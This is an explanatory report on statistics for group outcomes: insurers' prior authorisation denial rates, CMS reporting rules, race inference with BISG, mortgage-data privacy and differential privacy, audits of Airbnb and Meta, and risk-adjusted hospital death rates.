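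The rule made counts optional, and insurers did not report them consistently. This matters most in Medicaid and on HealthCare.gov, because Medicare Advantage insurers have separately reported counts to the government for several years.

### Why a stricter insurer can have a lower denial rate

An insurer decides which treatments need its permission, so it controls the denominator of its own denial rate. One insurer might review a wide range of routine treatments, while another might review only those that doctors often order unnecessarily.

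| | Broad review | Narrow review |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests reviewed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests denied | 400 | 400 |
| Denial rate | 5% | 20% |

The two insurers have the same number of members, and each denies 400 requests. The first has a much lower denial rate because it also makes doctors ask permission for thousands of treatments that it then approves. The choice of denominator changes the conclusion, as it does with the reference population for false face matches. A patient comparing insurers would learn more from denials per member, together with requests per member as a measure of paperwork.

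KFF found this pattern among real insurers in an earlier analysis of Medicare Advantage. Insurers that received more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so denials per member were similar across insurers with different denial rates.

The pattern also affects KFF's averages, which weight each contract by its number of members. If the two insurers in the table were contracts of one company, weighting them equally would give a denial rate of 12.5%, although the company would have denied 800 of 10,000 requests, or 8%. This may help explain a difference between two of KFF's publications. In April, KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) gave UnitedHealthcare's approval rate in Medicare Advantage as 95%, but the August analysis put its parent company's denial rate for standard requests at 17%. Checking how much of the difference comes from weighting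 would require the number of requests in each contract.

Exempting reliable doctors from review has a similar effect. Some insurers run "gold card" programmes, which waive prior authorisation for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of 600 requests from reliable doctors and 20% of 400 requests from other doctors. It denies 30 + 80 = 110 of 1,000 requests, or 11%. If it then exempts the reliable doctors, it denies 80 of the remaining 400, or 20%. Its denial rate almost doubles, although it denies 30 fewer requests and the reliable doctors no longer have to submit their 600.

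### Simpson's paradox

Averages can also mislead when the mix of services differs, as they did when mortgage applicants' credit scores differed. KFF warns that a market could have a higher denial rate because its patients more often request the services insurers are most likely to refuse. Denial rates could differ between groups of patients within one plan for the same reason.

Suppose an insurer denies 5% of requests for imaging and 30% of requests for post-acute care, such as a stay in a rehabilitation centre after hospital. It applies those rates to everyone. Two groups each make 200 requests, but one group mostly needs imaging.

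| | Mostly imaging: requests | Mostly imaging: denied | Half post-acute: requests | Half post-acute: denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 180 | 9 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Post-acute care | 20 | 6 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Total | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 200 | 35 (17.5%) |

The second group's denial rate is 2.3 times as high, even though the insurer treats the two groups identically within each service.

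The opposite can also happen. Here the insurer denies group B more often than group A for both services.

| | Group A: requests | Group A: denied | Group B: requests | Group B: denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 100 | 5 (5%) | 160 | 16 (10%) |
| Post-acute care | 100 | 25 (25%) | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| Total | 200 | 30 (15%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |

Both groups have a denial rate of 15% because a larger share of group B's requests are for the service the insurer usually approves. If group B had requested 180 scans and 20 post-acute stays, the insurer would have denied 25 of its requests (18 scans and 7 stays), or 12.5%, and group B would have appeared favoured.

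Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A pattern that holds within every category can disappear or reverse when the categories are combined. This can happen only if denial rates differ between services and the groups request those services in different proportions. Otherwise, the overall gap will at least point in the same direction as the gaps within each service.

A reader who had each group's denial rate for each service could correct for the mix by applying both groups' rates to the same set of requests. Across the two groups, 65% of requests were for imaging and 35% were for post-acute care. If each group had that mix, the insurer would deny 12% of group A's requests (0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 25%) and 18.75% of group B's (0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 35%). Hospital report cards use a more elaborate adjustment for how ill each hospital's patients were.

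However, the adjustment can hide harm caused by the insurer's own criteria, as controls can in mortgage studies. If the criteria for post-acute care are unjustifiably strict, the group that needs that care most is harmed most, yet the adjusted rates in the first example would still be equal. Hospitals say this is a real problem, and the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) cited an investigation that found major Medicare Advantage plans disproportionately restricting access to rehabilitation hospitals, nursing facilities and home health care. The overall rate for each group is therefore still worth publishing alongside the rates for each service.

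### How the government withdrew the group-level rule

In April 2023, CMS told every Medicare Advantage plan to set up a committee to review its prior authorisation policies. In April 2024, it added that the committee must include someone with expertise in health equity and must publish the yearly analysis of results by patient group on the plan's website. CMS (2024) said the goal was to increase transparency and identify disproportionate effects on the three groups.

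The agency had some reason to suspect such effects. Correa's *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules* cites data showing that people eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid received up to twice as many denials as other members, despite making fewer requests on average. This does not show that plans treated similar requests differently, because the mix of services alone produced a bigger difference in the first example above.

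The Biden administration's draft rule for 2026 would have helped to separate the two explanations by making plans report the group results for each service. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's *Reconciliation Developments, Medicare Advantage, And Other Issues* (2025), the draft would also have required plans to provide services equitably whether people or automated systems made the decisions. The Trump administration adopted neither proposal in its final rule of April 2025, although it said it would continue to consider whether AI needed further rules. Some commenters had objected that the detailed breakdown was too complex and would be costly to produce.

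On 16 June 2025, CMS announced that it would not enforce the original requirement either. On 25 November it proposed abolishing the requirement, and it did so in its final rule for 2027, issued on 2 April 2026, two days after insurers' first overall rates were due. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) listed the change among several intended to remove "duplicative and burdensome regulatory requirements". *Summary of CMSs Contract Year 2027 Proposed Rule for Medicare Programs* (2026), by the consultancy Wakely, reports that CMS also considered the analysis ineffective for gathering baseline data and preferred to collect the information in other ways.

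The agency's concern about data quality was reasonable. Without a breakdown by service, the analysis would have been open to Simpson's paradox, so a fair plan could have looked biased, or a biased plan fair, because of the services its members needed. But the agency had declined to add that breakdown a year earlier. The claim of duplication is weaker, because the overall rates are not broken down by patient group.

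The burden on plans was also probably smaller than on employers, who have to ask job applicants for their race, which many applicants do not give. Government programmes already record who receives the low-income subsidy or Medicaid, but a plan would still have had to analyse the data, appoint a qualified committee member and publish the results each year.

The AHA asked CMS to explain in detail how it would collect information on overturned denials, decision times and insurers' internal criteria before it abolished the existing method, but did not insist on keeping this analysis. Hospitals lose money when insurers refuse to pay, so the association has an interest in exposing denials, but its request was reasonable. Correa objected that the suspension removed the first opportunity to compare approvals by income, Medicaid eligibility and disability. Plans may still make the comparison, but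 they don't have to publish it. The Medicare Rights Center, which advises people on Medicare, also regretted that the final rule removed the analysis.

### Separating AI's decisions from people's

None of these figures, including those in the abandoned analysis, would show what AI contributed to the denials. Suppose an insurer denies 120 of 1,000 requests and publishes a denial rate of 12%. Its software may have approved 700 simple requests and left the other 300 to doctors, who studied them and denied 120. Or the software may have recommended all 120 denials, and the doctors may have signed them without reading the files.

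Recording automated and human decisions separately would help, but comparing their denial rates could still mislead. In the first case, the software has a denial rate of 0% and the doctors have one of 40% (120 of 300). The software sends all the difficult requests to the doctors, so their higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they are stricter.

The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, a bill before Congress, would make Medicare Advantage plans report the number and percentage of requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. The usefulness of these figures would depend heavily on whether regulators counted denials that software recommended and doctors merely signed. Another bill described by Patil and Graham would require a physician to make each denial. That might protect patients, but it would make a count of purely automated denials useless, because the count would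 always be zero.

A more informative record would contain the software's recommendation, the decision that followed, whether a person changed the recommendation, and the result of any appeal. Mortgage lenders already report what their underwriting software recommended, so Federal Reserve economists could study the software and the staff separately. With such records for each service and patient group, researchers could see whether reviewers overruled the software more readily for some patients than for others.

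Even these records would not show what the reviewers would have decided without the software, because its recommendations can influence them. To find out, an insurer could send a random sample of requests to reviewers who cannot see the recommendations and compare their decisions with those of reviewers who can.

### The 2026 proposal to add counts

In 2026 CMS proposed to make insurers publish the numbers behind their percentages and to standardise the denominators. Insurers would also have to report how many requests remained denied after appeal, and publish separate figures for prescription drugs, except in Medicare drug plans, which have their own reporting rules. In the meantime, numerators and denominators are "expected" but not required in the agency's updated template for the 2027 reporting period.

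Counts would solve several of the problems above. Readers could calculate the final denial rate and see how much an insurer relied on prior authorisation. They could also tell whether an insurer that reported overturning 0% of appealed denials had rejected 500 appeals or received none.

Counts would not reveal a gap that the average hides. In the second example of Simpson's paradox, they would show 30 denials out of 200 requests for each group. The proposal does not require results by service, and KFF's account does not mention a breakdown by patient group.

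Some states collect more detail. In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit counts for each category of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a range of in-network services, including some with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy. The state could not have identified those services from an overall approval rate.

The federal government also wants more detailed data for its own use. In June 2025, the month CMS suspended the group-level rule, AHA's *Health Plan Accountability Update* (2025) reported that CMS planned to collect granular data from Medicare Advantage plans for its audits. Plans can now submit figures for specific services through a voluntary pilot. The administration has said it intends to require more detailed reporting from the 2027 plan year, but KFF does not expect the data to be available for several years.

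## Privacy when group data are collected and published

Denial rates for each service and patient group would be more informative than an insurer's average, but every extra breakdown requires more personal data and bases each figure on fewer people. To report by group, an organisation has to hold data on people's race, health or other sensitive traits, which it could lose or misuse even if it never published anything. Publication can also let outsiders work out facts about particular people, even if the organisation keeps its records secure.

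### Asking people, using official records or inferring race

The simplest way to learn someone's race or sex is to ask. The answer reflects how people see themselves, and they can decline to give it. Many do, which is why both New York's hiring audits and the mortgage records are incomplete. Some may fear that the answer will count against them. An employer can keep the answers from its recruiters, but applicants have to trust that it does so.

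Official records avoid the problem of unanswered questions for the people they cover. A health plan can learn from government data which members receive a low-income subsidy. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) used North Carolina's voter data, which include race, to study who sees advertisements on Facebook. They aimed ads at Black voters in some parts of the state and white voters in others, so Meta's figures on where each ad appeared also showed the race of its audience. But official records contain only what a government had reason to record, and people who gave information for one purpose may object to its use for another.

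An organisation that cannot ask people which group they belong to, or look it up, may infer it. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, so anyone checking this lending for discrimination usually has to estimate applicants' race.

A person's own answer about their race isn't always the best basis for measuring discrimination. A host who turns away a guest because of her race is reacting to the race he perceives from her name and photograph, which may differ from the one she would give on a form.

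### How a surname and an address become an estimate of race

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and updates it with the person's address. For someone with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [P(*k* | *s*) × P(*g* | *k*)].

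P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The sum runs over every group *k*, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group.

Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a person with that surname lives in an area with a relatively large Black population.

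| Group | Share of people with the surname | Members living in the area, per 100,000 nationally | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50/2.30 = 21.7% |
| Black | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.60/2.30 = 69.6% |
| Other | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20/2.30 = 8.7% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but the address makes it much more likely that she is Black. Many organisations then turn the probability into a label. With a threshold of 50%, they would give everyone with this surname and address the label "Black", and 30% of those labels would be wrong. A higher threshold would produce fewer errors but leave more people without a label.

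### How errors in inferred race change the measured gap

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of Black applicants and 90% of white ones. Suppose also that a quarter of the applicants BISG labels Black are white, and a tenth of those it labels white are Black. If mislabelled applicants are approved at the same rate as others of their race, the lender's approval rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 90% = 75% for people labelled Black and 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 70% = 88% for people labelled white. The measured gap is 13 percentage points, although the true gap is 20.

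However, the people BISG mislabels often differ from the rest of their group. BISG is most likely to label a Black person white if she lives in a mostly white area, where residents may also be richer. Suppose 60 of 100 Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, and the lender approves 36 of them. The other 40 live in mostly white areas, and it approves 34. All 400 white applicants live in mostly white areas, and it approves 360. If BISG labels everyone by area alone, the approval rates are 36/60 = 60% for people labelled Black and 394/440 = 89.5% for people labelled white. The measured gap is 29.5 points, but the true gap is still 20 (70% against 90%).

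Using the probabilities as weights avoids the arbitrary threshold. Each applicant in the worked case would count as 0.696 of a person in the Black total and 0.217 in the white total. But weighting treats everyone with the same surname and address alike, so it misses part of the gap if the lender favours white applicants over Black neighbours with the same name. The best check is to ask a sample of people their race and compare their answers with the estimates.

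### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data revealing racial or ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other traits unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so reporting by sex is legally easier than reporting by race. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that indirectly reveal a listed trait, so inferring the trait from other data does not avoid it. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, and a job applicant may not feel free to refuse.

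The AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception that lets the developer of a high-risk system, such as a tool for hiring or credit scoring, use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

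As adopted, the exception had two weaknesses for outcome reporting. It covered developers but not the employers or banks that use a system, which usually know whom they rejected. It also permitted the analysis without requiring anyone to publish the results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, and relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both supported widening the exception but insisted on keeping "strictly necessary".

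### How someone could trace a mortgage record

Removing names from a file is not enough to protect the people in it, because others may still be able to work out whom a record describes, usually by linking it to other data. This is called re-identification. In the United States, for example, lenders report loans under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) so that the public can see how they serve different communities. In many counties, anyone can also look up a deed showing that a named person borrowed a certain sum from a certain bank to buy a certain house. If the bank reported only one loan of that size in the neighbourhood under HMDA, that record must be the borrower's. It also contains the borrower's race and income, which the deed does not.

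Federal regulators first released individual mortgage application records in October 1991, after deleting the application number and the dates of the application and the decision. In 2005 Federal Reserve researchers found that more than 90% of records in a year's data had a unique combination of lender, neighbourhood and loan amount. A unique record can be traced to a person only if another source contains the same details along with a name. Refused applicants have no mortgage deed, so such matching mainly exposes people who got a loan. A neighbour or relative who already knew about an application could still recognise its record.

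### What the consumer bureau withholds

When Congress expanded the records in 2010, it told the CFPB to protect applicants' privacy without defeating the purpose of disclosure. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019) sets out a balancing test. The data create a privacy risk only if they substantially help to identify a person and also reveal something about that person that is not already public and could be harmful or sensitive. If the public benefit of disclosing a field does not justify the risk, the bureau withholds the field or makes it less precise.

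| Treatment | Fields |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Loan identifier, dates of application and decision, property address, credit score, loan officer's identifier, result from the automated underwriting system, free-text answers |
| Made less precise | Loan amount, property value, age, some debt-to-income ratios, number of homes in an apartment building |
| Published as reported | Race, ethnicity, sex, income, census tract, lender, decision, standard reasons for denial, interest rate and many loan terms |

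The lender's name and the census tract (a small statistical area) make re-identification easier. The bureau publishes them anyway, because without them nobody could check how a particular lender serves a particular neighbourhood.

The bureau publishes the midpoint of a $10,000 band instead of the exact loan amount, so a loan of $117,834 appears as $115,000. Consumer groups objected that such a wide band ruins the data on small loans, while an industry commenter said it does too little to hide large ones. Both were right about the effect, since the band is 20% of a $50,000 loan and 1% of a $1 million loan. The bureau considered bands proportional to the loan but feared that someone could work backwards to the exact amount.

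Readers can learn more from blurred fields by combining them. Suppose a record gives a property value of $205,000 and a loan amount of $155,000, each the midpoint of a $10,000 range, and debts secured on the property equal to 78% of its value. The property is worth between $200,000 and $210,000, so if the buyer has only one loan, the loan is between $156,000 and $163,800. The published loan amount also puts it below $160,000, so the reader has narrowed a $10,000 range to $4,000. The bureau knew about this problem but judged that a reader often could not tell whether a buyer had only one loan.

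For the debt-to-income ratio, the bureau publishes exact figures from 36% up to 50% and only ranges for ratios outside that band. Many lenders use 36% as a benchmark, and other important limits lie between 40% and 50%, so exact figures in this band help researchers compare similar applicants. The bureau reports very high ratios only as "60% or more", partly because they could attract debt-relief scammers.

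Credit scores and the software's results do not appear in public records, so they do not help to identify anyone. The bureau still withheld them because they would be sensitive if someone identified the borrower by other means. One industry commenter argued that sensitivity alone should not justify withholding them when re-identification was unlikely. The bureau replied that the commenter had underestimated that likelihood.

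Consumer groups proposed publishing each credit score as a percentile or as a z-score, which measures how far a score is from the average. The bureau refused because either would reveal almost as much as the score itself. Its reasoning is sound, since a borrower in the bottom 5% has a bad score on any scale. The groups also proposed publishing the distribution of scores for each lender and census tract. This would have protected individuals better, although it could still reveal a borrower's score where a lender made only one or two loans in a tract. The bureau said only that it would consider releasing more information. NCRC's *Robust data on home lending essential to fair and equitable treatment* called the complete exclusion of credit scores one of the largest losses for consumer advocates.

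The groups pointed out that an unfavourable recommendation from the software is no more embarrassing than a denial, which the bureau does publish. That argument is good for refused applicants but weaker for someone who got a loan despite an unfavourable recommendation. Nothing else in the public record would reveal the recommendation, and she, unlike a refused applicant, could be identified from a deed. Two owners of such software also wanted the results kept secret because competitors might use them to work out how the software operates.

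### The industry's objection and the reply

A group of industry commenters told the bureau that outsiders could identify more than 80% of the loans in the older public files, and that the new fields would raise the figure to "virtually 100%". They relied on a 2017 paper by the economist Anthony Yezer. Yezer matched 2014 mortgage records to public records and identified 72% of one lender's borrowers in a neighbourhood where he considered identification harder than elsewhere in the county. The bureau could not work out where the 80% figure came from.

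NCRC pointed out in a detailed rebuttal that the Mortgage Bankers Association had paid for the paper. It also argued that matching was too much work to attract criminals, because the country has more than 3,000 counties and some let users view only a few deeds at a time. Better data were available from a company called RealtyTrac, which sold borrowers' names and addresses with details of their loans, any bankruptcy and whether they faced foreclosure, for about eight cents a record. Neither NCRC nor the bureau knew of anyone who had used HMDA data to harm a borrower.

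The comparison with commercial data is NCRC's best argument, at least for fraud and predatory marketing. But NCRC also argued that commercial data could not replace HMDA because they lack race and income. By the same reasoning, a linked HMDA record reveals the borrower's race and income when the commercial file does not. The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because a person who receives a misleading offer usually cannot tell where the sender got her details.

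Yezer's result is evidence that matching was possible, but it comes from data with loan amounts rounded to the nearest $1,000. The bureau expected its $10,000 bands to make far fewer records unique but published no new match rate, so neither side's figures measure the risk in the current file. NCRC accepted that an unusual borrower, such as the only Japanese woman to take out a loan in a neighbourhood, might still be identifiable.

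### How readers can recover a suppressed figure

Even when only totals are published, a total that covers very few people can reveal information about them. The usual precaution is small-cell suppression, or withholding figures that cover fewer than a minimum number of people. New York similarly allows ratios to be left out for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the purpose is reliability, and the counts are still published.

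Suppression fails if readers can find the missing number by subtraction. Suppose a lender withholds the results of its six Native American applicants.

| | Approved | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Black | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Native American | withheld | withheld | 6 |
| All | 234 | 72 | 306 |

Even if the lender withholds the row for Native American applicants, a reader can subtract the other rows from the totals and find that it approved 234 − 160 − 70 = 4 of them and denied 72 − 40 − 30 = 2. To prevent this, the lender would have to withhold a second row. If it also hid the 70 approvals and 30 denials of Black applicants, a reader would know only that it approved 74 Black and Native American applicants together, and anywhere from zero to six of those could be Native American. Readers would lose little in this example, because they could still work out that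 the lender approved between 68 and 74 of its 100 Black applicants. Deciding which extra cells to hide is much harder in a table with dozens of groups and branches.

Subtracting one report's figures from another's can also reveal a person's outcome. If a lender reports that it had approved nine of 12 Native American applicants by the end of November and nine of 13 by the end of December, anyone who knows who the 13th applicant was can tell that the lender refused that person. Each report looks harmless alone, and whoever prepares the first one can't know what later reports will contain.

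### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding calibrated random noise to the figures before publication. It limits how much any one person's presence in the data can affect the result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one person, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published figure. *M* satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results *S*,

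Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller epsilon gives more protection. At an epsilon of 0.5, no result is more than *e*<sup>0.5</sup> (about 1.65) times as likely with a person's record as without it, so even a reader who knows everyone else's data can learn little about her.

The standard method for a count is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change the number of approvals by at most one, so the distribution needs a scale of 1/ε, or 2 when ε is 0.5. At that scale, the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 people, and the noise is at most six people in either direction 95% of the time.

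The noise is the same size whether the group has 20 members or 2,000, so it changes the approval rate much more in the smaller group. The figures in the table apply when the lender publishes the exact size of each group and adds noise only to the number of approvals.

| Applicants | Approved | True rate | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of 95% of published rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 14 points | 30% to 90% |
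| 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.4 points | 57% to 63% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 0.14 points | 59.7% to 60.3% |

Protection therefore reduces accuracy most for the smallest groups, whose rates were already the least reliable. If each applicant had an independent 60% chance of approval, chance alone would give the approval rate a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in a group of 20 and 1.1 points in a group of 2,000. The privacy noise is larger than this chance variation in the small group and negligible in the large one. A large disadvantage for the group of 20 could easily disappear from the published figures, or a fair lender could appear biased.

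A larger epsilon would reduce the noise but weaken privacy. At an epsilon of 5, the noise in the rate for the group of 20 would fall to 1.4 points, but a result could be 148 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Combining five years of data is often better, although readers would have to wait longer to see a change. If 20 different people applied each year, the group would have 100 members, and noise added once at an epsilon of 0.5 would move its rate by about 2.8 points.

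Repeated publication also weakens privacy protection, because epsilons add up. A New York hiring audit counts each applicant by sex, by race and by the two combined. Three tables with an epsilon of 0.5 each would have a total epsilon of 1.5. To keep the total at 0.5, the auditor would have to give each table a third of that, raising the standard deviation of every count from 2.8 to 8.5 people.

### Airbnb's figures on perceived race

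Through Project Lighthouse, which it started in the United States in 2020, the home-rental company Airbnb measures how often guests of different perceived races succeed in booking the place they want. For its first figures, it took a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judged each guest's race from a first name and profile photograph, as Fortune (2022) reported. Airbnb says in its *2024 update* (2024) that it studies trends in aggregate and does not link perceived race to particular accounts.

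Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compared the results for 2021 with those for 2023.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived to be Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, guests perceived to be white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate for Black guests relative to white guests | 8.6/5.9 = 1.46 | 5.2/3.8 = 1.37 |

Airbnb reported that it had nearly halved the gap between how often requests by Black and white guests failed, which is correct in percentage points. But requests by Black guests were still 1.37 times as likely to fail as those by white guests, only slightly less than before. The gap narrowed mostly because requests failed less often for everyone.

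The rate includes bookings through Instant Book, which do not need the host's approval. This makes sense for measuring guests' experience, but it makes any discrimination by hosts look smaller. Suppose half of each group's booking attempts are instant and always succeed, and hosts accept 90% of the other requests from white guests and 80% of those from Black guests. The overall rates are 95% and 90%, so a 10-point gap in hosts' decisions appears as a five-point gap.

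The design collects nothing from guests and measures the trait that hosts can see. But readers have only Airbnb's summary, so they have to trust the company's classification of names and photographs and its calculations.

### Meta's reports on housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System has an outside reviewer. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that showed housing advertisements to some groups more than others. Meta agreed to change its system but did not admit liability. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta built the Variance Reduction System to make the audience that sees an ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

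Meta takes sex from users' profiles and infers race with BISG, using a 50% threshold. For each ad, it compares each group's share of the ad's views with that group's share of the eligible audience's views of all ads in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible audience's views, but men account for 40% of the ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

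The settlement set targets for the share of ads with low variance. The reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, covered May to August 2024 in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The figures below are for ads with more than 1,000 views.

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
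| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's own calculation matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied, so it verified Meta's arithmetic without verifying the underlying counts.

Meta adds differential-privacy noise to the counts by race. To test the effect of the noise, Guidehouse gave Meta invented data on users and ads and had Meta process the data 30 times. One ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%, although its views were identical every time. The noise alone could therefore move that ad from meeting the 5% limit to failing the 10% limit. But the noise barely changed the overall share of ads within the 5% limit, which stayed between 53.9% and 54.3% across all the invented ads with at least 300 views.

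The noise can also bias the results. Meta replaces any negative count with zero, since an ad cannot have fewer than zero views. With Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.5, a true count of zero would become one on average. Guidehouse found that this correction can make an ad that reached very few people in a group look more balanced than it was. In its test, the share of ads within the 5% limit was 53.5% without noise and 54.1% with it. Using a BISG threshold of 60% had a larger effect, raising the share within the 10% limit by about two percentage points and lowering the share within the 5% limit by about two. Meta had beaten its targets for race by more than these differences.

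Imana and colleagues are more critical of the noise. They report that Meta did not disclose epsilon in its public documentation or to the reviewer, although Guidehouse writes that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department defines the privacy settings. Without a public value, outsiders whose results differ from Meta's cannot tell whether noise caused the difference. Imana and colleagues also question what the noise protects, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can run BISG. The noise could also hide whether a particular person saw an ad, but Meta sends the data to a reviewer, not the public. The company should at least have explained which threat the noise was meant to prevent.

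Their objections to the measure itself are stronger. It counts views rather than people, so if an ad reaches 60 men and 40 women, Meta can balance it by showing it again to 20 of the women, and no additional woman learns about the home. The targets also count every ad equally. Nine balanced ads with 1,000 views each and one unbalanced ad with a million views would score 90%, although more than 99% of the views came from the unbalanced ad. In experiments with pairs of identical ads, Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person.

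The Justice Department's page lists five reports by Guidehouse. The latest is from October 2024 and was revised that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025.

### Giving selected researchers the full data

An organisation can give a few approved researchers the full records instead of making the data less precise for everyone. The researchers typically work on a secure system, and staff check their results before release. Confidential mortgage records, for example, let Federal Reserve economists explain much more of the racial gap in denials than researchers could with the public file.

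Restricted access is especially useful for small groups because researchers can analyse exact counts and combine years or places before anything is published. Their results still need the same protection as any other published table, since a regression on a group of six people could reveal as much as a table cell with a count of six.

The main disadvantage is that someone has to choose the researchers. An agency or company may favour people it expects to be friendly, and critics cannot repeat the analysis. One industry commenter suggested that regulators' access to HMDA data would be enough, but the CFPB answered that Congress had written the law to inform the public. The bureau also added a marker to the public file so that outsiders and officials could use the same data. The marker shows which loans are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, which the blurred amounts often do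 not show. Another agency needs this information when it uses HMDA records to set the two companies' housing goals. The agency could have used the confidential amounts, but then the public could not have checked its work.

Public and restricted data work best together. The public mortgage file lets anyone find a lender with an unusual gap, and the confidential version lets a smaller number of people test the explanation. Meta's arrangement has no equivalent of the confidential file, because its reviewer sees only totals. Imana and colleagues avoided this limit by buying ads like any other customer, which required no permission from Meta and gave them evidence on costs that the reviewer did not have. However, outsiders can use this method only where they can make test requests, so they could not use it to learn a hospital's death rates.

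## Adjusting for differences between cases in hospital report cards

A hospital's death rate depends on both how ill its patients were on arrival and how well it treated them, much as an insurer's denial rate depends on which services its members need. Since December 1990, New York State has published hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for differences between patients. Deaths fell after the reports began, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall came from better care and whether surgeons protected their ratings by turning away the sickest patients.

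### How New York came to publish death rates

In the first half of 1989, death rates after open-heart surgery at New York hospitals ranged from 2.2% to 14.3% (Normand and Shahian, 2007, *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*). The state's health commissioner had seen similar differences in 1988 and could not tell whether the hospitals with high rates gave worse care or took sicker patients. The health department therefore began collecting clinical details about each patient, according to a history of the programme by Hannan and colleagues.

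According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, the department first released the adjusted rates to the New York Times with the hospitals identified by number, then named the hospitals the next day. Figures for individual surgeons came out after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, and the department began publishing them in 1992. The reports were still appearing when West Side Spirit's *Lenox Hill's Cardiac Program Ranked among New York State's Best* (2023) described the double asterisk one hospital had earned for its low death rate.

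Raw death rates make hospitals that accept difficult cases look worse. Suppose that 1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die, whichever hospital treats them. A hospital where one patient in ten is high-risk will have a death rate of 1.9%, and one where four in ten are high-risk will have a rate of 4.6%. The second hospital could more than halve its rate by accepting fewer high-risk patients, without improving its care. In 1986, the federal government published hospital death rates without adjusting enough for how ill patients were, and a hospice was among the institutions with high rates.

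### How risk adjustment works

The first step is to estimate each patient's risk of dying from what doctors knew before the operation. Statisticians usually do this with a logistic regression, which gives each risk factor a weight. If *p* is the probability of death, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on describe the patient's age, kidney function and other characteristics, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

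The weights come from the records of all patients in the state. In the model for Massachusetts, which published its first report in 2004, cardiogenic shock (a sudden failure of the heart to pump enough blood) multiplied the odds of death by 3.16. Shock therefore raised a 2% risk of death to about 6%.

Adding up these probabilities gives the number of deaths to expect if the hospital's patients had received average care. Fifty patients with a 2% risk and 50 with a 6% risk would produce 1 + 3 = 4 expected deaths. The last step is to compare that number with the deaths that occurred:

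adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × overall death rate in the state.

The first Massachusetts report covered operations at 13 hospitals in 2002. Normand and Shahian report that two of the hospitals had 15 deaths each and that the overall death rate was 2.19%.

| | Hospital 3 | Hospital 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 381 | 419 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 15 | 15 |
| Raw death rate | 3.94% | 3.58% |
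| Expected death rate | 2.94% | 1.91% |
| Expected deaths | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Observed/expected | 1.34 | 1.87 |
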